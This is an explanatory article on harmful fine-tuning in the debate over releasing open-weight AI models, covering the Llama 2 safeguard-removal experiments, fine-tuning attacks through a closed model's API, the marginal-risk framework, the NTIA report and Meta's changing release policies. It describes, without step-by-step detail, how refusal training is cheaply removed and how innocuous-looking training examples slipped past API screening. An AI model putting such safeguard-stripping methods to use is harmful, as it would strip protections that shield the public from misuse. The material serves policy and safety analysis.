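# Harmful fine-tuning in the debate over releasing open-weight AI models

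## 2023: cheap removal of Llama 2's safeguards and the case against open release

Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight AI model. Meta's Llama models are the best-known early examples. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, keeps the weights, and other people use the model through a website or an API, an interface that lets outside programs send it requests. Developers of both kinds of model add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm, but only the developer of a closed model still controls them after release. Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, or fine-tune it, to remove safeguards or add dangerous abilities.

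Since 2023, harmful fine-tuning has been a standard argument against releasing the weights of the most capable models. Few people now dispute that it works, but there is still disagreement about what it implies for open release.

### What refusal training changes

A language model's weights are billions of numbers that determine how it turns input text into output. Developers set them in stages. The main training, which takes most of the computing, teaches the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and in doing so the model learns grammar, facts, programming and much else. This produces a base model, which will continue almost any text. Refusal training later teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

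Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) describes how the company built safeguards into Llama 2-Chat, the conversational version of the model it released in July 2023. Meta first trained the model on demonstrations of safe answers to provocative prompts. It then used reinforcement learning, with a second model scoring answers for safety. Finally, it generated safer answers by placing a reminder to be responsible before each prompt, and trained the model to give those answers without the reminder. According to *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023), Meta hired more than 350 people for the demonstrations alone.

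All this work adjusts the same weights, by the same arithmetic, as any other fine-tuning. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the arithmetic out. Slightly simplified, it starts from pairs of a request $u_i$ and a target answer $a_i$, and looks for the change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights $\theta$ that minimises

$$-\sum_i \log p(a_i \mid u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta).$$

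This training makes the target answers as probable as possible, and the formula is the same whether those answers are refusals or helpful replies. Meta used this kind of training to make refusals likely, and someone with the weights can use it to make them unlikely again.

The reversal is cheap because refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in place. Users had already shown this with jailbreaks, prompts worded to get around a model's refusals, which would yield nothing if the knowledge were gone. Henderson, Qi and colleagues found further evidence in their fine-tuning experiments. Their policy brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024), points out that after training on ten harmful examples, the models also complied with kinds of request that were not in the training data, such as requests for malware. Ten examples cannot teach a model to program,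 so the training had only changed whether the model would use an ability it already had.

Arguments about open release often fail to distinguish three acts that differ considerably in difficulty. Deleting a content filter is the easiest, because a filter is separate code that checks a model's inputs or outputs. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) observe in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that deleting a single line of code removed the filter from the image generator Stable Diffusion. Removing refusals means changing the model's weights, which takes a little training. Adding a dangerous ability that the model never had is harder still, because it requires data that teach the skill and the computing power and expertise to train on them. The Llama 2 experiments of 2023 tested the removal of refusals. Gade and his co-authors expected that fine-tuning could also make Llama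 2 better at deception or harassment, but they did not test this.

### The Llama 2 experiments

Two overlapping groups, with several members from the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, reported the main results in the autumn of 2023. Gade and colleagues spent less than $200 fine-tuning the version of Llama 2-Chat with 13 billion weights (13B). On a public set of 520 harmful instructions, the original model refused 99% of the time and the altered one about 2%. Given three attempts at each instruction, the altered model never refused all three times. It scored slightly lower than the original on most general tests of ability and slightly higher on one.

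Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, also removed the safeguards from the largest Llama 2 model, again for under $200 and on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs AI models. Meta's model refused 744 (95%) of 783 harmful requests in seven categories of misuse, while the altered model refused five (0.6%). General ability did not suffer, and scores on two standard benchmarks rose by a point each. Neither group published its altered model or its training data.

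Refusal rates measure how often a model declines to answer, not how useful its answers are. Gade and his co-authors partly checked usefulness by having a person rate how helpful the answers were, and the ratings were between moderately and very helpful. This doesn't show that a criminal would gain anything from them. Fine-tuning also removed a safeguard that was already easy to bypass in part. Lermen and his co-authors found that a simple prompting trick alone cut the refusal rates of the ordinary Llama 2-Chat models to between 35% and 55%.

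The comparison between the cost of training Llama 2 and the cost of removing its safeguards became the most quotable part of the argument. Seger and colleagues estimated that the 70B model had cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, based on Meta's figure of 1,720,320 GPU-hours and a price of $1 to $2 an hour. Removing its safeguards cost less than $200, so training cost more than 8,500 times as much by the low estimate and more than 17,000 times as much by the high one. Gade and his co-authors put the cost of training the 13B model at about $553,000, at least 2,700 times the cost of removing its safeguards. Neither the training costs nor the removal costs include salaries, so the ratios are useful for little more than orders of magnitude.

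The $200 removed the model's refusals but added no new abilities. Meta had already paid to develop those abilities and gave them away with the download. The ratio between the two costs does show that the price of removing the safeguards will deter almost nobody, even people who could never have trained such a model themselves.

An attacker did not need to remove Llama 2's safeguards, because Meta released the base models alongside the chat models, and a base model has no refusal training. Someone who wanted a Llama 2 that never refused could train the base model to follow instructions. This route would have stayed open even if nobody could remove the refusal training from the chat models. Developers were also already publishing variants without guardrails. Gade and his co-authors tested one 13B derivative, free for anyone to download, that refused only 13% of the 520 instructions.

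Llama 2 is obsolete, but newer open-weight models have the same weakness. By July 2024, removing the refusals from Meta's newer 70B model cost less than $2.50, according to *Badllama 3* (2024). The result fitted in a small file that other people could add to their own copies, so only one person had to do the work. In the broadest recent test, *TamperBench* (2026), Hossain, Kowal and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, five of which had extra defences. They scored harmful compliance from 0 to 1 and counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth. All 21 models were vulnerable to at least one attack, with worst-case scores above 0.74. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reported that protections added after the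 main training often took little effort to undo, though the effort varies and is not always clear. The institute had a higher opinion of filtering the training data, though fine-tuning can weaken that protection too.

### Seger and colleagues' case against some open releases

In September 2023, shortly before the Llama 2 results, Elizabeth Seger of the Centre for the Governance of AI and many co-authors published the fullest early statement of the policy argument. They used "open-source" for any model whose architecture and weights are free to download, whatever the licence, so their argument applies to what are now called open-weight models.

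One argument against open release is that users can switch off filters and train away refusals once the weights are public. In 2023, there was no reliable way to prevent this. Another argument concerns oversight. The owner of an API can inspect the data customers submit for fine-tuning, but nobody can inspect what happens on a private machine, where users might restore abilities the developer had suppressed or add new ones. A developer who tests a model behind an API and finds it well behaved has therefore learned little about how it will behave after release.

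Release is also irreversible. A developer who discovers a serious flaw cannot recall the copies or make anyone install a corrected version. Seger and her co-authors add that people have a reason to install a security patch for ordinary software, because it protects them. But a safety update for an AI model often removes an ability, so users who want that ability have good reason to keep the old version.

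Advocates of openness had a ready reply from software, where publishing code lets many people find and fix its flaws, so that openness favours defenders over attackers. To test the analogy, Seger and colleagues borrowed a framework from the researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe. Whether publication helps attack or defence depends, in this framework, on

- whether attackers or defenders would have obtained the knowledge anyway,
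- how well each can absorb and apply it,
- how many additional people will work on defences,
- whether effective fixes exist,
- how easily those fixes spread.

Software does well on these counts. Attackers tend to find its vulnerabilities anyway, a patch usually closes the hole completely, and automatic updates carry the patch to most machines. With AI models, researchers often cannot find what in the weights causes a fault, and fixes tend to be partial. Some misuse, such as a convincing fake video of a politician, exploits no bug and calls for changes in society instead of a patch. Seger and her co-authors tentatively concluded that openness favours offence over defence, and said that the balance would vary with the model and the use. This conclusion is the least settled part of their case, because it rests on general reasoning about future systems and not on a count of attacks prevented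 or enabled.

The last step in the argument is that developers can get much of what open release offers by other means, mainly structured access, which gives outsiders controlled use of a model, for example through a monitored API, without giving them its weights. Vetted auditors could examine a model before release. Researchers could have special APIs with wider permissions, and a developer could release a model in stages and watch how people misuse the early versions. Seger and her co-authors acknowledged shortcomings. Some research on how models work internally needs nearly complete access to the weights. A company that chooses its own auditors may choose friendly ones. Weights shared with selected researchers may leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did earlier in 2023, reaching the public internet a week after Meta began sharing them. Open release was also clearly better for letting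 many people build new applications.

The paper's conclusion was narrower than later summaries often suggest. It argued that some highly capable models, likely to appear in the near future, would be too risky to open-source, at least at first, but might become safe to release later as society grew more resilient and safety methods improved. It also said that before releasing a highly capable model, developers should rigorously assess its risks, including how someone could fine-tune or otherwise modify it for misuse. A footnote adds that the authors "do not claim that existing models are already too risky". Meta, by then a particularly vocal supporter of open release, could have accepted these conclusions and still released Llama 2.

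The same footnote states that the paper makes no prediction about the next generation of models. This fits poorly with an earlier passage, which calls it prudent to assume that the next generation could be capable enough to create extreme risks. The two are compatible, since one can prepare for something without predicting it, but much of the paper's urgency comes from the earlier passage.

### From removable safeguards to dangerous release

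In October 2023, Gade, Ladish and Lermen (2023), in *unRLHF*, presented the cheap removal of refusals as in itself "making a case against open-sourcing model weights". But a model without safeguards is only as dangerous as its abilities allow, so the argument must also show that the underlying model can give serious help to someone intent on harm, or that a misuser could realistically train it to. It must also show that the release adds to what that person could already do, the question of marginal risk that dominated the debate in 2024, and that the added harm outweighs the benefits of openness.

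There was little evidence that Llama 2 itself could cause serious harm. Gade and his co-authors thought it probably could cause harm at scale, mainly through phishing, harassment and disinformation, but wrote that the severity was unknown. Lermen and colleagues, citing 2024 studies on biological threats, called the misuse risk from the models of the time limited and expected the real danger to come from future models. Both groups ended by asking developers to assess the risks of fine-tuning before releasing weights. Seger and her co-authors made the same recommendation, and the experiments support it.

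The premise has since become easier to defend. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the AI security group FAR.AI, reports that in tests on Llama 3 models, the dangerous capabilities left after safeguards were removed grew with model size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. Hossain and colleagues note that leading developers of closed models have recently warned that their models may be crossing dangerous thresholds. If those warnings are right, open-weight models will reach similar abilities within months, and their safeguards will still be easy to remove. Each release still needs its own evidence of what the model can do, which a refusal rate does not provide.

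### Closed models that customers can fine-tune

Harmful fine-tuning also worked on a closed model, which was an early complication for the case against open release. OpenAI had begun to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of its main models, by uploading examples through its API, while keeping the weights private. Qi and colleagues uploaded ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, then gave the model 330 prohibited requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers. The share of answers with the worst possible grade rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. With the same ten examples, the share for the 7B version of Llama 2-Chat, the smallest, rose from 0.3% to 50%.

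The result bears on Seger and her co-authors' point that an API owner can inspect the training data. OpenAI did inspect it, but as far as Qi and his co-authors could tell, its checks flagged none of their examples. A checker they built on GPT-4 did better, flagging all 100 of their openly harmful examples. However, ten other examples they wrote, with nothing overtly harmful in them, passed every check they tried, including their own, and still raised the rate of worst-graded answers to 87.3%. Fine-tuning on a popular and entirely innocent dataset also raised the rate, from 5.5% to 31.8%, so customers could weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to.

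Henderson and colleagues concluded that a closed model with a fine-tuning API is much closer in risk to an open-weight model than the usual debate assumed, and that policymakers should care less about the distinction. The experiments support this on cost and ease of attack. But an API owner can add refusal examples to the data a customer uploads, which in Qi and his co-authors' test cut the rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples from 91.8% to 23%. It can also filter the altered model's answers before the customer sees them, or shut the model down. The researchers told OpenAI of their findings before publication, and OpenAI could change the service for all its customers, but Meta could not do this for the copies of Llama 2 already on other people's machines.

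## 2024: the marginal-risk reply and the NTIA report

In February 2024, 25 researchers at universities, companies and non-profit organisations published the main academic reply to the case against open release, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024). They included Peter Henderson, who had worked on the fine-tuning experiments of Qi and his co-authors, and Joelle Pineau of Meta. The researchers accepted that fine-tuning can make a developer's safety training ineffective on open models, and wrote that closed models have a similar problem when customers can fine-tune them. But they argued that the case against release needed evidence of marginal risk, meaning the risk that an open model adds to what closed models and older technologies, such as web search, already make possible.

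They described five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones. More people can access them, users can customise them more freely and run them on their own machines, and the developer can neither withdraw a released model nor monitor how people use it. Seger and her co-authors had treated most of these properties as sources of danger, but the same properties are also why people want open models. A hospital can use one to process patient records without sending them to another company. Some people also have a good reason to remove safeguards. Researchers who simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech, have used models without safety filters because the filters would suppress what they were studying.

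### Six steps for measuring added risk

Marginal risk is a difference between two situations, so its size depends on which two an analyst compares. Kapoor and colleagues borrowed a method from computer security and asked that any analysis of a kind of misuse take six steps:

1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
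3. Describe the existing defences, both technical (such as spam filters) and legal.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, compared with existing tools or with a more restricted release, such as an API.
5. Judge how easily society could defend against the added risk, allowing for new defences.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The Llama 2 experiments address only part of the fourth step, because they did not test whether the person asking could have found the answer elsewhere.

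Kapoor and colleagues then assessed seven published studies, one for each kind of misuse commonly linked to open models, and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. The exception was a 2023 study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, which measured how common such material already was and traced most of it to the open image model Stable Diffusion. Seger and her co-authors' analysis of cyberattacks was one of the incomplete six. It described the threat only as malware in general, identified no particular attackers, and offered no evidence that open models had contributed to an attack. The criticism is accurate, though Seger and her co-authors were mostly arguing about future models, which could not yet have contributed to an attack.

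Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but does not by itself demonstrate that open models increase the risk. They also picked one study per kind of misuse and did not require it to have attempted a comparison, so six out of seven is not a failure rate for the whole field. A lack of evidence of marginal risk also does not show that the risk is low.

### Software flaws and faked sexual images

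Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases themselves and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software. Attackers have had such tools for years, and defenders use the same tools to find and fix flaws. The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated this work with open models. Language models were already helping defenders, for example by extending the reach of a popular tool that tests programs for flaws.

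Harmful fine-tuning hardly mattered in this case, because the models showed little refusal for it to remove. Kapoor and colleagues showed ChatGPT and Llama 2 a piece of code with a recently reported flaw, and both models found it. A program's owner can legitimately ask for its flaws, so a company monitoring its API would struggle to tell attackers from defenders.

The low rating assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Seger and her co-authors had tentatively reached the opposite view of that balance for AI models in general. The rating therefore applies to early 2024, and a more capable generation of models needs a new rating.

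The other case was non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of real people faked without their consent. This abuse also predates open models. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used cruder AI methods to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But a user can fine-tune an open image model to produce sexual images of a specific person, then share the altered model with people who have no technical skill. Developers of closed image models can enforce rules against this, but users of open models easily get around such rules. Kapoor and colleagues pointed to several real incidents and judged the marginal risk considerable.

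They also thought it was too late to stop the spread of the underlying models, many of which run on a phone or laptop. They recommended acting against the distribution of models tailored to this abuse, and against the images themselves. So restricting future model releases was not the obvious remedy, even where fine-tuning clearly caused harm.

### An experiment without an internet-only group

The sharpest dispute over what to compare concerned biological weapons. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) had 17 people play would-be bioterrorists trying to learn how to obtain a historical influenza virus. The researchers chose one that is unlikely to cause a pandemic today because of existing immunity. Participants questioned both Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B and a version that another developer had trained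 not to refuse requests, for about $200. They also searched the web as needed.

Meta's model almost always rejected openly malicious questions, and the altered one nearly always tried to answer. After one to three hours, no participant had enough information to obtain the virus, though one came very close. All but one said the altered model was much more helpful. In the researchers' own tests, the altered model could guide a user through the most accessible route in half an hour if the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes, which is hard for a novice. The researchers also spent about $20 training the altered model on virology papers, but this did not noticeably improve it, so the experiment was another test of removing refusals.

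Kapoor and colleagues objected that the study by Gopal and colleagues made no comparison with information already on the internet. Participants could use the web, but no group had only the web, so it is unclear how much the model contributed to their progress. The study also gave no evidence on how much a closed model would have helped someone who jailbroke or fine-tuned it. Gopal and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They claimed only that a language model makes the information quicker to find and understand, and that people are more likely to attempt what looks easy, not that the information was unavailable elsewhere. This is plausible, but the study needed a web-only group to measure the time saved.

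In early 2024, OpenAI and the research organisation RAND each published a study comparing people using a language model with people using only the internet. Kapoor and colleagues noted that neither study found a significant increase in access to the information needed for a biological attack. This suggests that the marginal risk was low for the models tested, although small studies can miss modest effects.

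The framework's designers said that it offers no way to weigh a release's marginal risks against its benefits, cannot cover risks that nobody has thought of, and cannot make companies coordinate, even when it shows that they need to. The baseline is also a problem, because if each open model is compared only with the last one, a series of small increases can add a great deal of risk without any single release failing the test. This matters because developers later adopted marginal risk as a test for their own releases.

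### The US government asks for comments

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 had already named the removal of safeguards as one of the security risks of publishing a model's weights. It also defined a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a general-purpose model that has at least tens of billions of weights and could seriously endanger security or public health. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public and report to the president on such models when their weights are widely available. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, carried out the work and received 332 comments in early 2024.

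Caleb Withers (2024) of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that users can reverse safety training fairly easily and cheaply. He added that models were not yet capable of sophisticated cyberattacks, partly because little of the relevant training data was public, but that a hostile state might have such data and could use it to fine-tune an open model. The Llama 2 experiments had not tested this danger, and a developer without the data cannot fully test for it before release. Withers wanted the US government to check regularly what datasets its adversaries held.

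The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on catastrophic risks from AI, took the most restrictive position of the three discussed here. MIRI (2024) argued that developers should release weights only if they can be confident that the release will not cause significant harm. It held that testing could not provide that confidence, because someone might later fine-tune the model to give it dangerous abilities it lacked in the tests. MIRI thought the models of 2024 probably could not cause a catastrophe, and saw the benefits for safety research as a reason to make them more open.

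The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, doubted that fragile safeguards were a key difference between open and closed models. CDT (2024) cited experiments by Qi and his co-authors on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and another in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 through its API with 340 examples and broke its safeguards 95% of the time. It also noted that the fake sexual images of Taylor Swift that had recently flooded social networks came from a closed Microsoft tool. Yet CDT conceded that Microsoft could adjust its filters afterwards, while the publisher of an open model could not, and this concession restores much of the difference CDT had questioned.

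All three agreed that fine-tuning can undo safety training, but they differed over the burden of proof. MIRI wanted developers to show that a release was safe, whereas CDT wanted evidence of a substantial marginal risk before the government imposed broad restrictions. If there were little evidence either way about a powerful future model, MIRI's rule would block its release and CDT's would allow it.

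### Evo and the data its developers left out

The comment from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) gave a real example of users adding what a developer had left out. Evo, announced in February 2024, is an AI model that was trained on genetic sequences and can generate new ones. Its developers had excluded certain viral data from its training as a precaution. According to the center, less than a month after its release someone had fine-tuned Evo on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The center concluded that when weights are public, a developer's decision to withhold a dangerous capability "is far from final".

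The viruses were adeno-associated viruses, which are not known to cause disease. Gene therapies use their shells to carry genes into cells. The case shows how soon users may train a model on a kind of data its developers had avoided, but not that anyone made Evo dangerous. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, later made a stronger claim. Its *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* treats the first Evo model as showing that users can already restore harmful viral data by fine-tuning. It adds that Evo was one of only a handful of biological design tools with any such safeguard.

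A biological design tool like Evo may produce information that is not published anywhere, so comparing it with a search engine makes less sense than it does for a chatbot that mostly repeats published information. Evo's 7 billion weights also put it below the size in the executive order's definition. None of this measures the added risk, and the Johns Hopkins center itself said it knew of no published evaluation of how much tools like Evo could help someone design a biological weapon.

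### What NTIA concluded

In July 2024 NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report used a strict version of marginal risk, counting a risk only if it was greater for open weights than for closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies and smaller AI models, and, for decisions about restricting release, greater than the risk from open models already in circulation. NTIA warned against reading this as permission to release an unsafe model merely because equally unsafe ones exist.

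NTIA accepted the fine-tuning evidence. Its *Public Safety* chapter cites the finding that removing Llama 2-Chat 13B's safeguards cost less than $200. The chapter uses this finding to support a sentence about malicious users exploiting a model's existing capabilities and adding to them, but the experiment removed refusals without adding capabilities. The chapter also cites Seger and her co-authors on the removal of safety features and on how a hosting company's precautions, such as screening what users send, "do not reliably work" on open weights. It also repeats their warning that attacks developed on open models can work on closed ones, as one jailbreak for Llama 2 did on GPT-4 and Claude.

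NTIA still concluded that there was too little evidence to show either that restrictions were currently appropriate or that they never would be. It stated that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons than information on the internet. But it also said in the same chapter that the comparison between open models, closed models and search engines "remains unclear", which is the more careful reading of the few studies available. NTIA found the added risk of cyberattacks uncertain and likely to vary with the attacker's existing skills.

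The agency recognised a problem with this reasoning. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so they may find the evidence that would justify restricting a model only after its release, when restriction can achieve little.

### Monitoring as a middle course

NTIA's *Policy Approaches* chapter considered three options. The government could restrict open weights through measures such as bans, export controls, licences or compulsory staged release. This might make biological weapons harder to develop, but it could also slow safety research, push developers abroad and face constitutional challenges on free speech grounds. Restrictions might also miss harms from small models, since many fake sexual images come from models well below the order's size threshold. At the other extreme, the government could leave open models alone or promote them through subsidies and purchasing. That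 would help small businesses and researchers, but leave the government poorly prepared if a dangerous model appeared.

NTIA advised against restrictions "at this time" and recommended that the government monitor the risks and keep the power to act. The government would collect evidence through research, audits and tests of models, including closed ones, whose abilities tend to reach open models later. For each risk, it would choose warning signs, set thresholds and list possible responses. If a threshold was crossed and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits, it could restrict access to a model's weights or take other measures.

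This was a reasonable answer to the problem of late evidence, but the government had to notice a danger in closed models and respond before the same ability appeared in an open one. NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway" and admitted that the government could not yet monitor or respond effectively to many of the risks. The interval was also shorter than some commenters had expected. MIRI had put the gap between closed and open models at roughly two years, and Withers thought it might widen. By 2026, the International AI Safety Report put the gap at less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

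The plan lost its political basis sooner, when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, was closer to NTIA's third option and encouraged open-weight models. It kept some monitoring by asking the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed US AI Safety Institute, to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks, but it set no thresholds for restricting open weights. The Action Plan asked NTIA to help more small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

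## Meta's position, from Llama 2 to Muse Spark Open

The Action Plan's support for open-weight models was close to what Meta, their most prominent defender, had asked the US government for in 2024. Meta calls these models "open source". It has never argued that every model should be open, and since 2023 it has repeatedly changed its position on which ones to release, partly for safety reasons and partly for commercial ones.

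### The LLaMA leak and the Llama 2 licence

In June 2023, a few months after the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked, US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risk of abuse before sharing the model. They thought the protections were minimal. They also complained that LLaMA would write a message asking for money while pretending to be someone's son, which ChatGPT refused to do. LLaMA would do this without any harmful fine-tuning, because it was a base model that had not been trained to refuse requests.

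A month later Meta released Llama 2, with chat versions that did refuse such requests, and let people download it if they accepted a licence and a use policy. Meta later told the NTIA that these terms forbid, among other things, breaking the law, planning activities that risk death or injury, and intentionally deceiving people. Such terms can restrain a company with a reputation and assets to lose, but a criminal can ignore them or get a copy from someone else without agreeing to anything. The licence therefore does not resolve the fine-tuning objection, which is about people who would break the rules anyway.

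### Meta's comment to the NTIA

In March 2024, Meta sent the NTIA a 48-page comment on open-weight models. The Llama 2 experiments had shown about five months earlier that removing a model's guardrails took hardly any money, but Meta treated the problem as minor. It wrote that a "sophisticated and resourced developer" might remove the guardrails. It described this as a risk of publishing a model's code along with its weights, and the articles it cited were about jailbreaking GPT models. On the next page, it acknowledged that the weights alone are enough for fine-tuning, given some data, standard software and computing power.

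Elsewhere in the comment, Meta took fine-tuning more seriously. Biden's executive order used the amount of computing that went into a model as a measure of risk. Meta opposed this, partly because smaller fine-tuned models could be just as risky with far less computing. The objection is reasonable, but it is also a reason to worry about what users might add to Meta's own models by fine-tuning them.

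Meta's main argument was that the government should judge open models by their marginal risk. It cited the framework of Kapoor and his co-authors, one of whom worked for Meta. Its example was phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to steal passwords or install malicious software. Criminals can write such messages without AI, and the messages do harm only when someone acts on them, so Meta preferred defences such as better authentication to restrictions on language models. This argument works well for phishing but less well for biological weapons, against which there is no defence comparable to a spam filter. Meta also offered no measurement of how much an altered Llama 2 would help someone make such a weapon.

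Meta conceded that problems in open models can be harder to fix, because the developer cannot issue patches as it would for ordinary software. It argued that outside scrutiny makes up for this. Since releasing Llama 2, Meta had tracked dozens of bug reports, requests and improvements from other developers, which had led to changes in the next generation. By contrast, a criminal who finds a flaw in a closed model will probably keep quiet, so the owner has to discover it alone.

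Outside scrutiny did quickly reveal the fine-tuning problem, but this did not lead to a fix. Removing the refusals from Meta's next 70B model was even cheaper.

Meta also pointed to tools that work alongside a model. The best known is Llama Guard, a content filter that companies can use to stop customers from misusing chatbots built on Llama 2. But whoever runs the model decides whether to install Llama Guard, so someone who has removed the model's refusals will leave it out.

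The comment's argument about secrecy is stronger, though it supports less than Meta wanted. Meta wrote that closed models "create an illusion of security", because thieves or insiders can take the weights, and then only the developer will know enough to respond. It cited the recent arrest of a man accused of stealing AI trade secrets from Google. It gave LLaMA's initial release to researchers as an example of its gradual approach, but did not mention that the model had leaked. Meta advised every developer to assume that bad actors might get hold of its weights.

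That is good advice, and it means that developers of closed models should also find out what their models could do without safeguards. Publishing weights is still riskier than keeping them secret, because publication is certain to give everyone access. A developer can reduce the chance of theft with better security, and a thief may keep the weights instead of sharing them.

When asked whether anyone could regain control of weights that were already public, Meta said a determined and capable actor could overcome every method it knew of. It therefore relied on assessing models before release. More than 350 people had red-teamed Llama 2 (tried to make it produce harmful output), and Meta had tested whether the model could help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. At a hacking convention in 2023, more than 2,500 people had attacked Llama 2 and its competitors. But Meta described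 no test of what Llama 2 could do after someone had retrained it to help with weapons.

Meta accepted that "not necessarily every model should be open sourced", and suggested that developers might give some highly advanced models to researchers first. It had already done this with Audiobox, which generates speech and other sounds. It published a demonstration and a paper, but gave only a small group of researchers access to the model because people might use it to impersonate voices. Meta also noted that training the next generation of language models might cost more than $1 billion, so giving them away might not make business sense. Meta and Seger's team therefore largely agreed that some models should not be released openly. They disagreed about how soon language models would become too dangerous to release, and Meta wanted developers to keep the decision. When the NTIA asked what the most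 severe risk of open weights was, Meta answered that the US might restrict them while other countries did not.

### Zuckerberg's 2024 letter and the first framework

Four months later, Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights. In an accompanying letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg argued that judging harm should start with whether a model helps more than a search engine does. He expected large institutions with more computing power to keep small groups of criminals in check if both had AI, and thought that hostile states would probably steal closed models anyway. He also acknowledged Meta's commercial interest. Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's AI as it had depended on Apple's phones, and because it did not sell access to its models, giving them away cost it less than it would cost OpenAI.

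Unlike Llama Guard or the licence, these arguments do not depend on the safeguards lasting. If a model with no refusals offers little beyond what a search engine does, removing the refusals does little harm. But that argument weakens as models improve. The hope that larger institutions will prevail is also more convincing for cyberattacks, which defenders can use AI to detect and block, than for epidemics.

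In February 2025, Meta published its first Frontier AI Framework, a policy for models that might contribute to a catastrophe. The framework prescribed "Do not release" for models at the "high" risk level and "Stop" for those at the "critical" level. Such a rule can answer the fine-tuning objection, because a model's refusals don't need to survive retraining if the developer withholds its weights. However, the levels were narrow. They depended mainly on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that only made one considerably easier could fall short of them.

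Zuckerberg sounded more cautious that July, in an essay about superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, reported the remark quoted in the title as a sign that Meta might release less. Meta had already told the NTIA essentially the same thing, but now seemed closer to acting on it.

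### Closed models and a new framework

On 8 April 2026, Meta announced Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, and kept it closed. Earlier Meta models had been free to download and modify, as Fortune (2026) noted, whereas this one mainly ran Meta's own assistant. Zuckerberg promised that the family would include open models. Meta then launched an API for Muse Spark 1.1, the first time it had sold access to its models, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. One of Zuckerberg's reasons for openness in 2024 had been that Meta did not sell such access.

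The day before the Muse Spark announcement, Meta replaced its 2025 framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. A model now reaches the high risk level if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, for example by helping people with modest skills to make a known biological weapon. This threshold is lower than before, so more models should reach it. But Meta also softened the consequence from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so it can release a high-risk model if it first shows that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

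A closed model's safeguards can include filters and monitoring that users cannot switch off, but an open-weight model's safeguards have to work even when users can change the model. The new framework addresses harmful fine-tuning directly. Meta says that before releasing weights, it will train the model in the relevant dangerous subjects to estimate the most a misuser could get out of it. It also says it will judge the safeguards on the assumption that adversaries can retrain the model. The same rules apply to a closed model that customers can fine-tune, which fits what Qi and his co-authors found with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

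This is a much better answer than the one Meta gave the NTIA, though the framework is vaguer about what counts as success. As an illustration, Meta would require a model above the moderate level to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test of dangerous biology questions, and at least 40% of the time under a typical set of attacks. Meta left the choice of attacks to its reports on individual models. If they include fine-tuning, few open-weight models are likely to pass, since the altered Llama 2 models refused almost nothing. If they don't, passing is weak evidence that an open release would be safe.

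### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best US models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers it accused of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more advanced one. In response, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the government not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed later, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models, did not sign. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety concerns to protect its business.

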